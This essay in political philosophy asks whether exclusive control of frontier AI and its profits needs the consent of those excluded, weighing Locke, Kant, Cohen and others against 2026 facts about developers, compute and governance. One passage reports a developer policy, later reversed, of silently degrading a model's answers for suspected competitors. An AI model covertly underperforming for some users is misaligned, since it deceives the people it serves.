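# Whether exclusive control of frontier AI and its gains needs the consent of those excluded

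## The claim, and who controls frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the means of making and running them. As of late 2026, a handful of companies develop these systems. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all in the United States. The developers decide what their systems will do, who may use them and on what terms. Most of the income goes to these companies, their investors and their suppliers.

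Under an old principle in the theory of property, nobody may claim something common for themselves alone without the agreement of those they shut out. Writers on property had land, pasture and fisheries in mind, but some critics of the AI companies now reason in much the same way about software. The political scientist Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, likens the companies to the East India Company, a private firm that taxed and judged millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. She writes that the AI companies are colonising "the accumulated knowledge of the entire human species" and that the people who live with their systems have "no exit and no voice".

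Exclusive control here means the power to decide how something is used and to keep others from using it or earning from it. The excluded are all those who lack a say over frontier AI, access to it, or a share in its gains, even if they have another of these. For example, a chatbot subscriber has access, and a pension fund with non-voting shares in a developer has part of the gains, but neither has a say.

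### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Some things belong to everyone.
2. Whoever takes exclusive control of a thing puts a new duty on everybody else, the duty to keep off it.
3. Nobody may impose such a duty alone where the thing is common.
4. Frontier AI is a common thing, or its developers made it out of common things.

If all four hold, developers may not keep frontier AI under exclusive control unless the excluded agree.

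Premise 2 is perhaps the least familiar. Before anyone fences a meadow, a passer-by who walks across it wrongs nobody. Once someone fences it and the law backs the fence, the same walk is a trespass. The walker now has a duty to the person who fenced it, without having agreed to one or done anything new. Premise 3 denies that people can impose such duties on strangers simply by an act of their own. Philosophers have disputed this for centuries, and the section "Deciding whether sole control of a common thing needs consent" tests it along with premises 1 and 2.

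Premise 4 is two premises joined by an "or". The first, that frontier AI is itself a common thing, is bold, since nobody had it before the companies built it. The second, that they built it from common things, is easier to believe, but the argument then also has to show that common ingredients give rise to some claim on the product. "Checking whether frontier AI is made from common things" examines the ingredients and that further step, and "Testing the comparison with land and natural resources" covers whether AI resembles the things for which the principle was designed.

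Premise 3 also has a long-standing exception. John Locke held that someone who takes something needs nobody's consent if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition now known as the proviso. Whether it excuses the developers depends on who loses and who gains, which "Measuring whether the excluded are left worse off" discusses. "Using common heritage law as a precedent" then covers places, such as the deep seabed, where states have acted on something like premises 1 and 3.

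### Veto, voice and share

The conclusion is about agreement, but people who invoke it often want different things: a veto, a voice or a share. If the excluded have a veto, they can refuse and the developer has to stop. If they have a voice, they take part in the decision, for instance through a vote or a board seat, but can still lose. If they have a share, they receive part of the gains but have no say. Strictly speaking, only a veto amounts to consent, because people haven't agreed to something unless they could have refused it.

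Current arguments mostly support something less than a veto for the excluded. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Furendal (2024) divides the case for public ownership into arguments from justice, about who receives the value AI creates, and arguments from democracy, about who decides how the technology develops. A sound argument from justice would justify giving the excluded a share, and a sound argument from democracy would justify giving them a voice. Neither would justify letting one person or a minority forbid the whole enterprise. Stanger's complaint about exit concerns the freedom to leave. She wants users to be able to take their history from one provider to another, as people do with a phone number. That would improve the terms of access without changing how votes or income are distributed.

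### What "common" can mean

How much the excluded can demand depends on the sense in which a thing belongs to everyone. Unowned commons, which older writers called negative community, are things that belong to nobody and that anyone may use or take. Anyone who picks blackberries on a public roadside, for example, may keep them. Under joint ownership, which is close to what the same writers called positive community, a thing belongs to all together, and no one may take or use it without the others' agreement. If three sisters inherit a house on such terms, none of them can move in or sell it unless the other two agree. On the view that people have equal claims, each person is entitled to an equal share of the common thing or its value but cannot veto its use. Waiters who pool their tips, for example, can each insist on an equal part at closing time but cannot stop the others from taking theirs.

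If everyone jointly owns a resource, each person can veto its use, and if everyone has an equal claim to it, each is owed a share. If nobody owns it, neither conclusion follows without further argument. For example, the first person to pick wild blackberries imposes a duty on later walkers not to take them from the basket, but hardly anyone thinks the picker should have asked their permission.

The four-premise argument risks equivocating. Premise 1 is easiest to accept in its weakest sense, that the earth or the stock of human knowledge belonged to nobody in particular. Premise 3 is easiest to accept in the stronger sense of joint property. An argument that switches between these senses proves nothing, so anyone who wants the conclusion has to defend both premises in the same sense.

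Economists distinguish two further properties, which don't depend on who owns a thing. A thing is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if its holder can feasibly keep people from using it, as a cinema does by checking tickets. The file that contains an AI model is non-rival, since a thousand copies work as well as one, but it is excludable, since its developer can withhold it from nearly everyone. The chips that run the model are both rival and excludable, while a published theorem is neither.

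### What the developers control

Nobody controls AI as such. Furendal points out that AI in the broadest sense is a set of mathematical and statistical methods or ideas. These are hard to claim even as intellectual property, and anyone may train a neural network. But companies can control particular things built with these methods and the means of building more, and they exclude people from each in a different way.

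Control of a frontier AI model centres on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. For the leading systems, only the developer and sometimes a close commercial partner can do this. Microsoft, for example, keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 under a deal that Fortune (2025) reported. Everyone else lacks access to the weights, chiefly because developers keep them secret, and trade secret and computer crime laws help protect that secrecy.

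Secrecy only partly fits premise 2. It obliges other people not to steal the model file but leaves them free to train an equally good model of their own, whereas fencing a meadow keeps everyone else out of that meadow.

The price of computing power stops nearly everyone from training a model of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in late 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By its count, the United States had almost fourteen times the capacity of the other six G7 countries combined. It projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster needed for it will cost about $20 billion. The paper concludes that no mid-sized economy can keep up alone, and bases its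 case for a joint programme on that conclusion.

National shares are a rough guide to who has control, since companies own most of the machines and developers rent much of what they use. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's October filing. No one else can rent a chip that is on a long lease to one developer, so one party's use of chips leaves less for others, unlike its use of the weights.

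Unpublished research, including knowledge of which training techniques work at scale and which failed, lies somewhere between the public methods and the secret weights. Academic institutions built most notable models until the mid-2010s. In 2023, by the count Furendal cites, industry released 108 foundation models (large general models on which others build products) and academia released 28. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that university researchers now have essentially no access to the best systems, although their field produced many of the ideas inside them. Scientists can still reach the frontier by taking a job at one of the companies, so this exclusion works through employment as well as secrecy. Konwinski is promoting a well-funded open research commons as an alternative, and he gives no figures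 for how much knowledge the companies hold back.

Konwinski also recounts that in 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and the company reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's belief that the decision was its own to make. The reversal suggests that customers and researchers have some informal influence, though nothing obliged Anthropic to listen to them.

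Most people encounter frontier AI as a service, under terms that the developer writes and can revise. Developers exclude them through contract, since they must agree to the terms or go without. Sometimes developers offer the public no terms at all. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company said this was because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

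In June Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It has also limited later models in the same line to vetted organisations, as the announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show. Since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

Anthropic excluded people by withholding the model from release, and those excluded could not buy access. Profit did not appear to be the motive. An opinion piece in UN Today observed that Anthropic gave up revenue to control who got access first, and that it acted without a government mandate or international oversight. Stanger grants that withholding the model may well have been responsible, but she objects that one firm made such a consequential decision by itself. Anthropic did consult others, since it reported continuing discussions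 with US officials about the model's abilities. Stanger's objection still holds if none of them had the authority to overrule the firm.

Governments can also shut people out. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order that normally restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The directive suspended access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

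Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also repeated the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. At least one developer therefore accepts an outside veto, but one held by a government rather than by the excluded at large.

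The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. In the same month, OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

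Separately, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up an officially voluntary framework under which developers give the US government up to 30 days of early access to new frontier models. Stanger reports that officials circulated the details privately in August to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The administration had still not published them by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. People outside the United States are in the weakest position, because they have no vote in the companies or in the government that can order the companies to cut them off.

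Votes in the companies are easier to trace, because Anthropic filed a registration document on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes in electing the remaining directors and on matters that go to shareholders generally. Buyers of the ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9% between them, however many shares they own. Employees receive a separate class of shares with votes on certain limited matters.

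Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports two conditions on the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

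Nobody outside these groups has a say. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people could include a very large part of humanity, but they have no vote. OpenAI's commercial arm has the same legal form, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a non-profit foundation appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation's board has eight members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The section "Working out whose consent would count" discusses whether bodies like these can stand in for the public.

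Shareholders' income from Anthropic is not proportional to their votes. The founders' special share and the trust's share earn nothing, while non-voting shares, held by Amazon, Google and others, earn the same as ordinary shares. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, by Lichtenberg's account, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. If the two share counts use the same base, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the equity and hold just over half of the general vote.

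When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, and it made about $41 million in grants during the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equal about 0.025% of the holding, though the holding in its new form was then only two months old.

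Ordinary company law excludes people without shares from any right to the profits. Once Anthropic lists its shares, anybody with savings can buy some, but most of the people now excluded will remain so. A large part of the wealth so far consists of what investors expect. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, against commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power.

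### How far the control is exclusive

No single company controls frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and each has exclusive control only over its own models. If one turns a customer away, that customer can usually go to another. This competition does more to widen access than to give people a vote or a share of the income, since a customer who switches companies gains neither.

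Open-weight models are a larger exception. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and then lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. These models trail the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag in late 2025 at three months for certain abilities and more than six months for released open models in general. The hardware is spreading as well. Stanger describes laptops due in autumn 2026 that can run a 120-billion-parameter model, which she regards as close to frontier ability.

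Open models are a limited exception. Some have restrictive licences; Meta's licence for Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap between open models and the newest closed ones. How much a gap of a few months matters depends on the use. It hardly affects someone who wants help with a letter, but it may matter a great deal to a hospital whose software the newest model can break into.

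More than a billion people now use AI. By Anthropic's description, Fable 5 alone had gone out to "hundreds of millions of people" when the June 2026 directive arrived. Most of these users have access but no say and no share in the income, and any account of their exclusion has to include what they get from using the systems. Their access is also insecure. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone.

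## Deciding whether sole control of a common thing needs consent

The first three premises come from a debate about land. Seventeenth-century writers on natural law looked for rules that hold even without a state, and most believed that God had given the earth to humankind in general. They therefore had to explain how one farmer could come to own a field.

### Property by agreement

The Dutch jurist Grotius (1625), in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, thought that people had agreed to the sole control of common things. On his account, people at first took whatever they needed from the common stock, and it was unjust to snatch away what someone else had taken. He borrowed a comparison from Cicero, in which the seats in a theatre are common but each spectator may claim the one he occupies. That claim lasts only as long as the performance, and the comparison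 doesn't support a right to keep the seat afterwards or to sell it.

As people and their flocks multiplied, sharing became inconvenient, and families divided the pastures and wells. Grotius denied that anyone could have started property just by deciding to keep something. Other people would not have known what he meant to keep, and several might have wanted the same thing. So people must have agreed to property, either expressly, as when they divided land, or tacitly, as when they let an occupier keep what he occupied.

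Grotius had no record of any such agreement and inferred it from the inconvenience of sharing. Nobody in his story has a chance to refuse. If consent requires the power to say no, his tacit consent is a presumption about what sensible people would have accepted.

Grotius used this presumption to work out the terms on which people hold property. He reasoned that those who introduced property would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness. He concluded that in extreme need the old common right revives, so a starving man who takes bread is not a thief. The man must first appeal to a magistrate or ask the owner, must not take from someone as desperate as himself, and must repay the owner when he can. Grotius also recognised a right to use another's property when the owner loses nothing by it, such as lighting a fire from a neighbour's flame, an example he took from Seneca.

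Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the next generation, made agreement more fundamental. In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), he argued that property and community both come directly from "the Covenants of Men". Before any covenant, he thought, things were open to everybody, and nobody had a duty to leave alone even what another person had gathered. Someone could eat acorns without asking, but a neighbour who grabbed them first did no wrong. Seizing a thing is only a bodily movement, and Pufendorf could not see how that could cancel other people's rights without their agreement. He held that people who are equal by nature have no authority to make laws for one another.

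With this reasoning, the four-premise argument can avoid equivocating over "common". Pufendorf starts from a commons that nobody owns, rather than one that everyone owns together, and argues from human equality that excluding others requires their agreement. On his view, people need agreement only to keep others from things, not to use them, and they can agree to exclude others from some things but not the rest. He imagined a long period in which acorns belonged to whoever gathered them while the oak belonged to nobody.

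### Filmer's objection and Locke's answer

The English royalist Sir Robert Filmer took the story of an agreement literally and asked how it could have happened. In *Observations concerning the originall of government*, which he published anonymously in 1652, he attacked Grotius, among others. He wrote that it would have been "a rare felicity" for all the men in the world to agree at one instant to give up common use. He argued that even one dissenter would have made the change unjust, because it would have robbed him of his right to use everything. Pomona College's *Property background* (2015) reprints the main passages.

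Filmer also objected to the English jurist John Selden's view that the first covenant passed down to later generations with its full force. If children have an equal interest in the earth from birth, and do not inherit it from their parents, Filmer saw no reason why their parents' bargain should bind them. He argued that if our ancestors could introduce property, people now alive must be able to abolish it, and anyone could then announce that he was resuming his natural right and take what he pleased.

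Filmer did not want anyone to have the power to withhold consent. He believed that God had given the world to Adam and that kings ruled as fathers do, and he wanted to show that the idea of original common ownership leads to absurdity. But his objection holds even if one rejects his view of kings. A rule that requires every person's actual consent can never be satisfied, and even if everyone alive did consent, the next birth would reopen the question. Relying on tacit consent avoids this problem but loses most of what makes consent valuable.

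In his *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke wanted to hold that the earth was given to everyone in common without accepting Filmer's conclusion. He asked when the acorns a man eats become his. They are plainly his once he has digested them, and no later moment is a better starting point than when he picked them up, which he did without anyone's permission. "If such a consent as that was necessary, Man had starved", Locke wrote. He argued that people must therefore be able to acquire things without others' consent, and that they do so by labour. Each person owns his own body and its work, so when he removes something from its natural state, he joins to it something that others have no right to. This gives him a title to it, at least where he meets the proviso.

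Locke's argument that people would starve if they needed everyone's consent to take food proves less than he needed. It shows that eating cannot require the whole world's permission, which Grotius and Pufendorf had never denied. In the eighteenth century Thomas Rutherforth pointed out that a man eating gathered acorns may simply be exercising the common right of use, so he can eat without waiting for consent and without having exclusive property in them. Eating an acorn also unavoidably uses it up, whereas an orchard remains after its owner has eaten, and fencing it keeps others out even when he is not eating.

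For land, then, labour alone has to justify ownership. Locke held that a man owns as much land as he tills and can use the product of, and denied that the man needs the consent of "all his Fellow-Commoners, all Mankind". He argued that God had commanded people to labour and that farming multiplied what the earth yielded. He reckoned that ten enclosed acres produce as much as a hundred left in common, so the encloser in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. This last argument depends on who gains and loses, so it would justify a taking only where the gain reaches the people shut out.

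Locke can also use labour to answer Pufendorf. Everyone already has a duty not to seize another person's work. When a man joins his work to a field, other people acquire no new duty, because the old one now extends to the field. Premise 2, that exclusive control puts a new duty on everybody else, would then be false. But this argument depends on the joining, which Locke never explained well. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why someone who pours his own tomato juice into the sea should gain the sea rather than just lose the juice. A farmer who sows a field has a good claim to the crop, but he needs a further argument to claim permanent control of the ground.

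Locke also accepted that nobody in England could enclose common land without the agreement of his fellow commoners. He wrote that this was because the law had left that land common, as the joint property of a parish or a country, and because what remained after the enclosure would not be as good for the rest as the whole had been. He traced estates larger than a family can use to money, which he said people had tacitly agreed to value. So on his account, labour without consent justifies only moderate holdings, and great inequality depends on an agreement about as weak as the one Grotius supposed.

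### Rousseau and Kant on who must agree

Rousseau, in *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), put the opposite case as a quarrel. A rich man defends his property by saying that he built this well and earned this spot by his industry. The poor answer that they never asked him to do the work and do not see why they should pay for it. They tell him he should have had "the express and universal consent of mankind" before taking more of the common subsistence than he needed to live.

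Rousseau required consent only for taking more than one's own maintenance. He agreed with Locke that nobody has to ask before eating. He even granted that only labour could have given rise to property, since a farmer's work gives him a claim to his crop, and so to the ground until harvest, and that claim continues from one harvest to the next. He and Locke disagreed about whether taking a surplus required consent. Filmer would have replied that nobody could ever collect the consent of all mankind. That is true, but Rousseau could take it as a reason against large fortunes, whereas Filmer took it as a reason against requiring consent.

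Rousseau did not think agreement would settle the matter either. In his story the rich, who have the most to lose from disorder, propose laws to protect everyone's possessions equally. The poor accept, and "all ran headlong to their chains". They could see the use of political institutions but lacked the experience to foresee the dangers. Their agreement turned what the rich had seized into a lawful right. Anyone who relies on consent to justify exclusive control must therefore say what the parties knew and what would have happened to them if they had refused.

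In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that one person's will cannot create a duty for others to keep off a thing he has declared to be his, because one person cannot make law for others without infringing their freedom. He thought labour could not create this duty either, because ownership is a relation between people, and working on a field does not put its neighbours under an obligation.

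Tomassini (2024), in *Property and the Will*, compares Kant with Gottfried Achenwall, a jurist whose work Kant knew well. Both thought ownership begins with an act of will. Achenwall thought the private will of the person acquiring the thing was enough, but Kant required a general will, and so held that ownership is possible only in a rightfully constituted state. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, treats this as one instance of a problem about all law. Somebody has to make, apply and enforce each law, and that person's power to choose must be reconciled with the freedom of the people the law binds. Kant worked out his answer while discussing how people acquire property.

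Kant held that a person outside the state can have a provisional title to a thing. If all holdings were void until a state existed, usable things would be out of everyone's reach, and the state would have no possessions to settle. The holder may keep the thing and defend it, provided he is ready to enter a common legal order with the people he excludes, and he may press them to enter it too. The title becomes conclusive only when public law confirms it. Kant's readers dispute how much force the title has before then, since he called such acquisition real in some places and merely provisional in others.

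For Kant, a law accords with the general will if a whole people could agree to it, so a citizen has no complaint merely because he would have refused. This avoids Filmer's objection, because no single dissenter can stop everything. It also gives citizens a part in making law, although Kant limited the vote to economically independent men. He added that all acquisition stays provisional until the original contract extends to the entire human race. Foreigners could therefore still question a title that one country's courts have confirmed, because they had no part in making that country's laws.

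### The liberty that a taker removes

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard reached a similar point in *Natural Property Rights* (1976) without Kant's theory of the state. He criticized the libertarian view that people can acquire property before any agreement exists, and that nobody may remove another person's rights without consent. These two claims are in tension, because whoever becomes the owner of an unowned meadow ends everyone else's liberty to cross it. A natural right to appropriate is therefore a right to remove other people's liberty without their consent. Libertarians can still defend such a right, but not simply by appealing to liberty.

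One reply is that the liberty was never worth much. Being at liberty to do something just means having no duty not to do it. Two tired walkers are both at liberty to use the only bench in a park, and when one sits down, the other loses an opportunity but has no grounds for complaint. The economist Anthony de Jasay makes this argument in an essay for Econlib, an economics website. He asks why a person who takes an opportunity should owe anything to others who could have taken it but didn't. People who were already using the thing also lose that use. He writes that on a hard-nosed view even they have no claim, because they did nothing to secure their access, while on a milder view the taker owes them some compensation. He thinks compensating people for lost opportunities would be much more awkward, because takers never leave as much for everybody who might want it.

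But the bench is a poor model of ownership. The sitter's claim, like the theatre spectator's, ends when he leaves, whereas an owner can go home and still forbid others to sit there. If the liberty to use unowned things has no protection, one person could also claim every bench in the park. De Jasay accepts such results and rejects the proviso as arbitrary. Most other defenders of taking without consent keep some version of the proviso, which suggests that they give other people's liberty more weight than the reply allows.

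Bas van der Vossen, a contemporary defender of natural property rights, gives a better answer by pointing out that people often change what strangers must do without asking them. The parents of a newborn, for example, put billions of people under a duty not to hurt it. Nobody thinks the parents have made a law for everyone, because people already had a duty not to hurt others and the birth only added one more person to whom it applies. Perhaps everyone likewise already has a duty to respect whatever others acquire in the right way, and the person who fences a meadow only adds the meadow to what that duty covers.

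The example of the baby shows that premise 3 is too strong if it forbids all one-sided changes to other people's duties. It gives less support to the claim that people have a duty to respect fences. Any morality that treats people as equals will protect a newborn, but property rules can differ greatly in how much one person may take, how long the title lasts, whether it passes to heirs and what the owner must give back. Each version favours some people over others, so people who live under these rules have a reasonable claim to take part in choosing them, even if no neighbour has to give permission before someone fences a particular meadow. This supports a voice in the rules of exclusive control, but not a veto over each act of taking.

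### Able and Infirm

One can give the excluded a veto only by assuming that everybody owned the thing jointly from the start. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this assumption in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). He imagined a world with two people, Able, who can work the land, and Infirm, who cannot work at all. Each owns himself, and they own the land jointly, so Able may not plant anything unless Infirm agrees.

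The result depends on how much Able can grow. If he cannot feed himself, both die. If he can feed one person but not two, Infirm gains nothing by refusing, so Able works and lives while Infirm dies. If he can feed exactly two, Infirm will withhold permission unless Able feeds them both. If he can grow more than that, they bargain over how to divide the surplus, and if he can also choose how hard to work, they bargain over its size too.

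Able's talent earns him nothing extra in this bargain. He controls two things the harvest requires, his labour and his permission, while Infirm controls only his own permission. But without Infirm's permission there is no harvest and both starve. Cohen compared them to two people who want to buy something that costs $101, when one has $100 and the other has $1. The person with $100 still can't buy it without the other's dollar.

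An invented example shows the effect of the veto. Suppose that the land yields 10 units of food, that one unit keeps a person alive and that the work costs Able no effort. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal, which here is nothing. If Infirm receives x, the product is x(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5, so they split the harvest evenly. If the work costs Able the equivalent of 2 units, the product becomes x(8 − x), so Infirm gets 4 and Able gets 6. Able's 2 extra units only repay his effort. Each has a net gain of 4, so Able's skill still earns him nothing extra.

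If the land is instead unowned and Able may take it, he keeps all 10 units and Infirm lives on whatever Able chooses to give him. If each owns half the land, Able can grow 5 units on his own half without permission, so they bargain only over the 5 he could grow on Infirm's half. In the same model, again assuming that work takes no effort, Infirm ends up with 2.5 units and Able with 7.5, so in this example the veto is worth twice as much to Infirm as half the land.

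Cohen was answering Nozick, who had argued that people who own themselves will end up with unequal wealth unless somebody violates their rights. Able and Infirm own themselves, yet they can end up equal. One objection is that Able's self-ownership is now worthless, because he can't plant a seed without Infirm's permission. Cohen replied that a worker who owns no land or capital also needs an owner's permission before he can use his powers to make a living. Either Able and the worker are both self-owners in the sense Nozick cares about, or Nozick's own system fails to protect self-ownership.

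The worker's position differs somewhat from Able's, because the worker can try another employer and may save enough to buy land, while Able faces one person whose refusal is final. A defender of markets can therefore say that competition gives the worker's self-ownership some substance. But the defender then concedes something to Cohen by making self-ownership depend on how many owners there are and what terms they offer.

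De Jasay rejects joint ownership as an arbitrary starting point and remarks that the Soviet Union came close to achieving it. The comparison fails because joint ownership gives each owner a veto, and no Soviet citizen could veto the use of a factory. His charge of arbitrariness is stronger, but it also applies to Nozick, who assumed that land was originally unowned. Neither assumption is self-evident, and Cohen introduced joint ownership mainly to test Nozick's argument.

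A stronger objection to the veto is the number of people who would hold it. Two people can bargain, but if several billion each have a veto, one spiteful or mistaken refusal is enough to stop everyone, as Filmer saw. Even standing on a piece of ground uses it, so people could not lawfully stand anywhere while they waited for everyone's consent. Joint ownership suits a house that three sisters inherit, but few people defend it as an account of the whole earth, even among philosophers who want resources shared equally.

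### Payment in place of consent

Many of those philosophers would let people take things without consent but require them to pay compensation. States already take land this way to build roads. A farmer who would never sell his field can lose it for a price set by a tribunal. He is entitled to the money but can't refuse the sale.

Thomas Paine made the classic case in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. People could rightfully occupy land, but they had not made it and had no right to claim any part of it forever. Farmers had made improvements, however, and these could not be separated from the soil. Paine therefore proposed that farmers keep the land but pay a ground-rent, which would be distributed in cash to young adults and the old. He insisted that they were owed this money by right and that it was not charity.

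Left-libertarians have turned this into a general theory. They hold, as Nozick did, that each person fully owns himself, but they add that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner gives each person in the world an equal share of the value of those resources. Suppose that four people settle an island whose bare land would rent for 100 a year, so that each has a claim to 25. One fences land that would rent for 60, another fences land that would rent for 40, and the other two take none. The first owes 35 a year and the second 15, and the two without land receive 25 each. Houses and crops don't count towards the shares, because the settlers made them. The two without land are entitled to their payments, but they cannot forbid the fences.

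Equal shares of land may still leave someone like Infirm badly off. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka therefore proposes shares that give people equal chances of a good life. He describes an island where the disabled inhabitants receive all the seafront and the others receive the farmland. The farmers then trade food for access to the beach, so nobody has to force them to work. Peter Vallentyne also rejects any need for permission. He holds that people may appropriate unowned resources if they pay the value of the rights they claim, and that the money should go towards making opportunities more equal.

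Payment removes Filmer's problem, because no single person can block a taking by refusing the money. But it brings back Kant's problem in another form. Someone has to decide what the bare land is worth and how much of its value comes from improvement, and the person who fenced it is a poor judge. If he sets the price, he is still imposing his will on the others. A fair payment therefore needs a procedure that both sides can accept, which gives the excluded at least a small say as well as their share.

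Payment may also fail to replace what people have lost. De Jasay asks whether free beef made up for the buffalo hunts that Native Americans lost when settlers took their land, and thinks almost any answer can be disputed. A market price measures what bidders would pay, which can leave out the value of a way of life or the independence of people who had been feeding themselves. Where a taking causes such losses, the case for seeking consent first is stronger than the left-libertarian scheme allows.

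Mathias Risse, in *On Global Justice* (2012), requires less of those who take resources. He holds that humankind owns the earth in common, which he distinguishes from joint ownership and equal division. Each co-owner may use the earth and must have the opportunity to meet his basic needs from it. Societies may set up private property so long as they preserve that opportunity. Risse doubts that anyone could measure the value of all resources well enough to divide it equally, and he sees no reason to give each person a veto. A landowner who leaves everyone else able to meet their basic needs would owe them nothing more on this ground, however rich he became.

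What people can demand when someone takes a common thing depends on how it was common beforehand:

| Starting point | What the excluded can claim | Main condition or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unowned commons | Nothing, if one person can create a title alone; a voice in the rules, if equals cannot bind one another | Most who allow taking without consent add the proviso |
| Joint ownership | A veto, and usually a share through bargaining | One refusal stops everyone |
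| Equal claims | A share of the value, without a veto | Somebody must set the price fairly |
| Risse's common ownership | A minimum share, enough to meet basic needs | Sets no limit on wealth above that floor |
| Kant's provisional title | A voice, through a legal order that can confirm or change the title | The title stays provisional towards people outside that order |

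## Checking whether frontier AI is made from common things

Premise 4 holds that frontier AI is a common thing or that its developers made it out of common things. Hardly anyone disputes that the second claim is true in a loose sense, since developers train their models on text by millions of strangers and use mathematics that nobody owns. But common ingredients don't always give other people a claim on the product. A salt maker who boils seawater owes nothing to other users of the sea, because they are free to do the same, but a villager who fells the oak on the village green owes the other villagers something, because they have rights in the oak. So for each ingredient of AI, we need to ask whether anyone has rights in it that limit what a developer may do.

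### Training data and copyright

Much of the training data is not common property. Copyright lets the owner of a recent novel or news article forbid others to copy it. Each owner therefore has a strict veto, but only over the copying of their own work. In the United States, fair use limits this veto by allowing some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier has a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

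The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. That is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The first payments were due by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). The money compensates for how Anthropic obtained the books. If the company had bought them, Alsup's reasoning would have let it train on them without asking the authors, who get no stake in the models or say over them.

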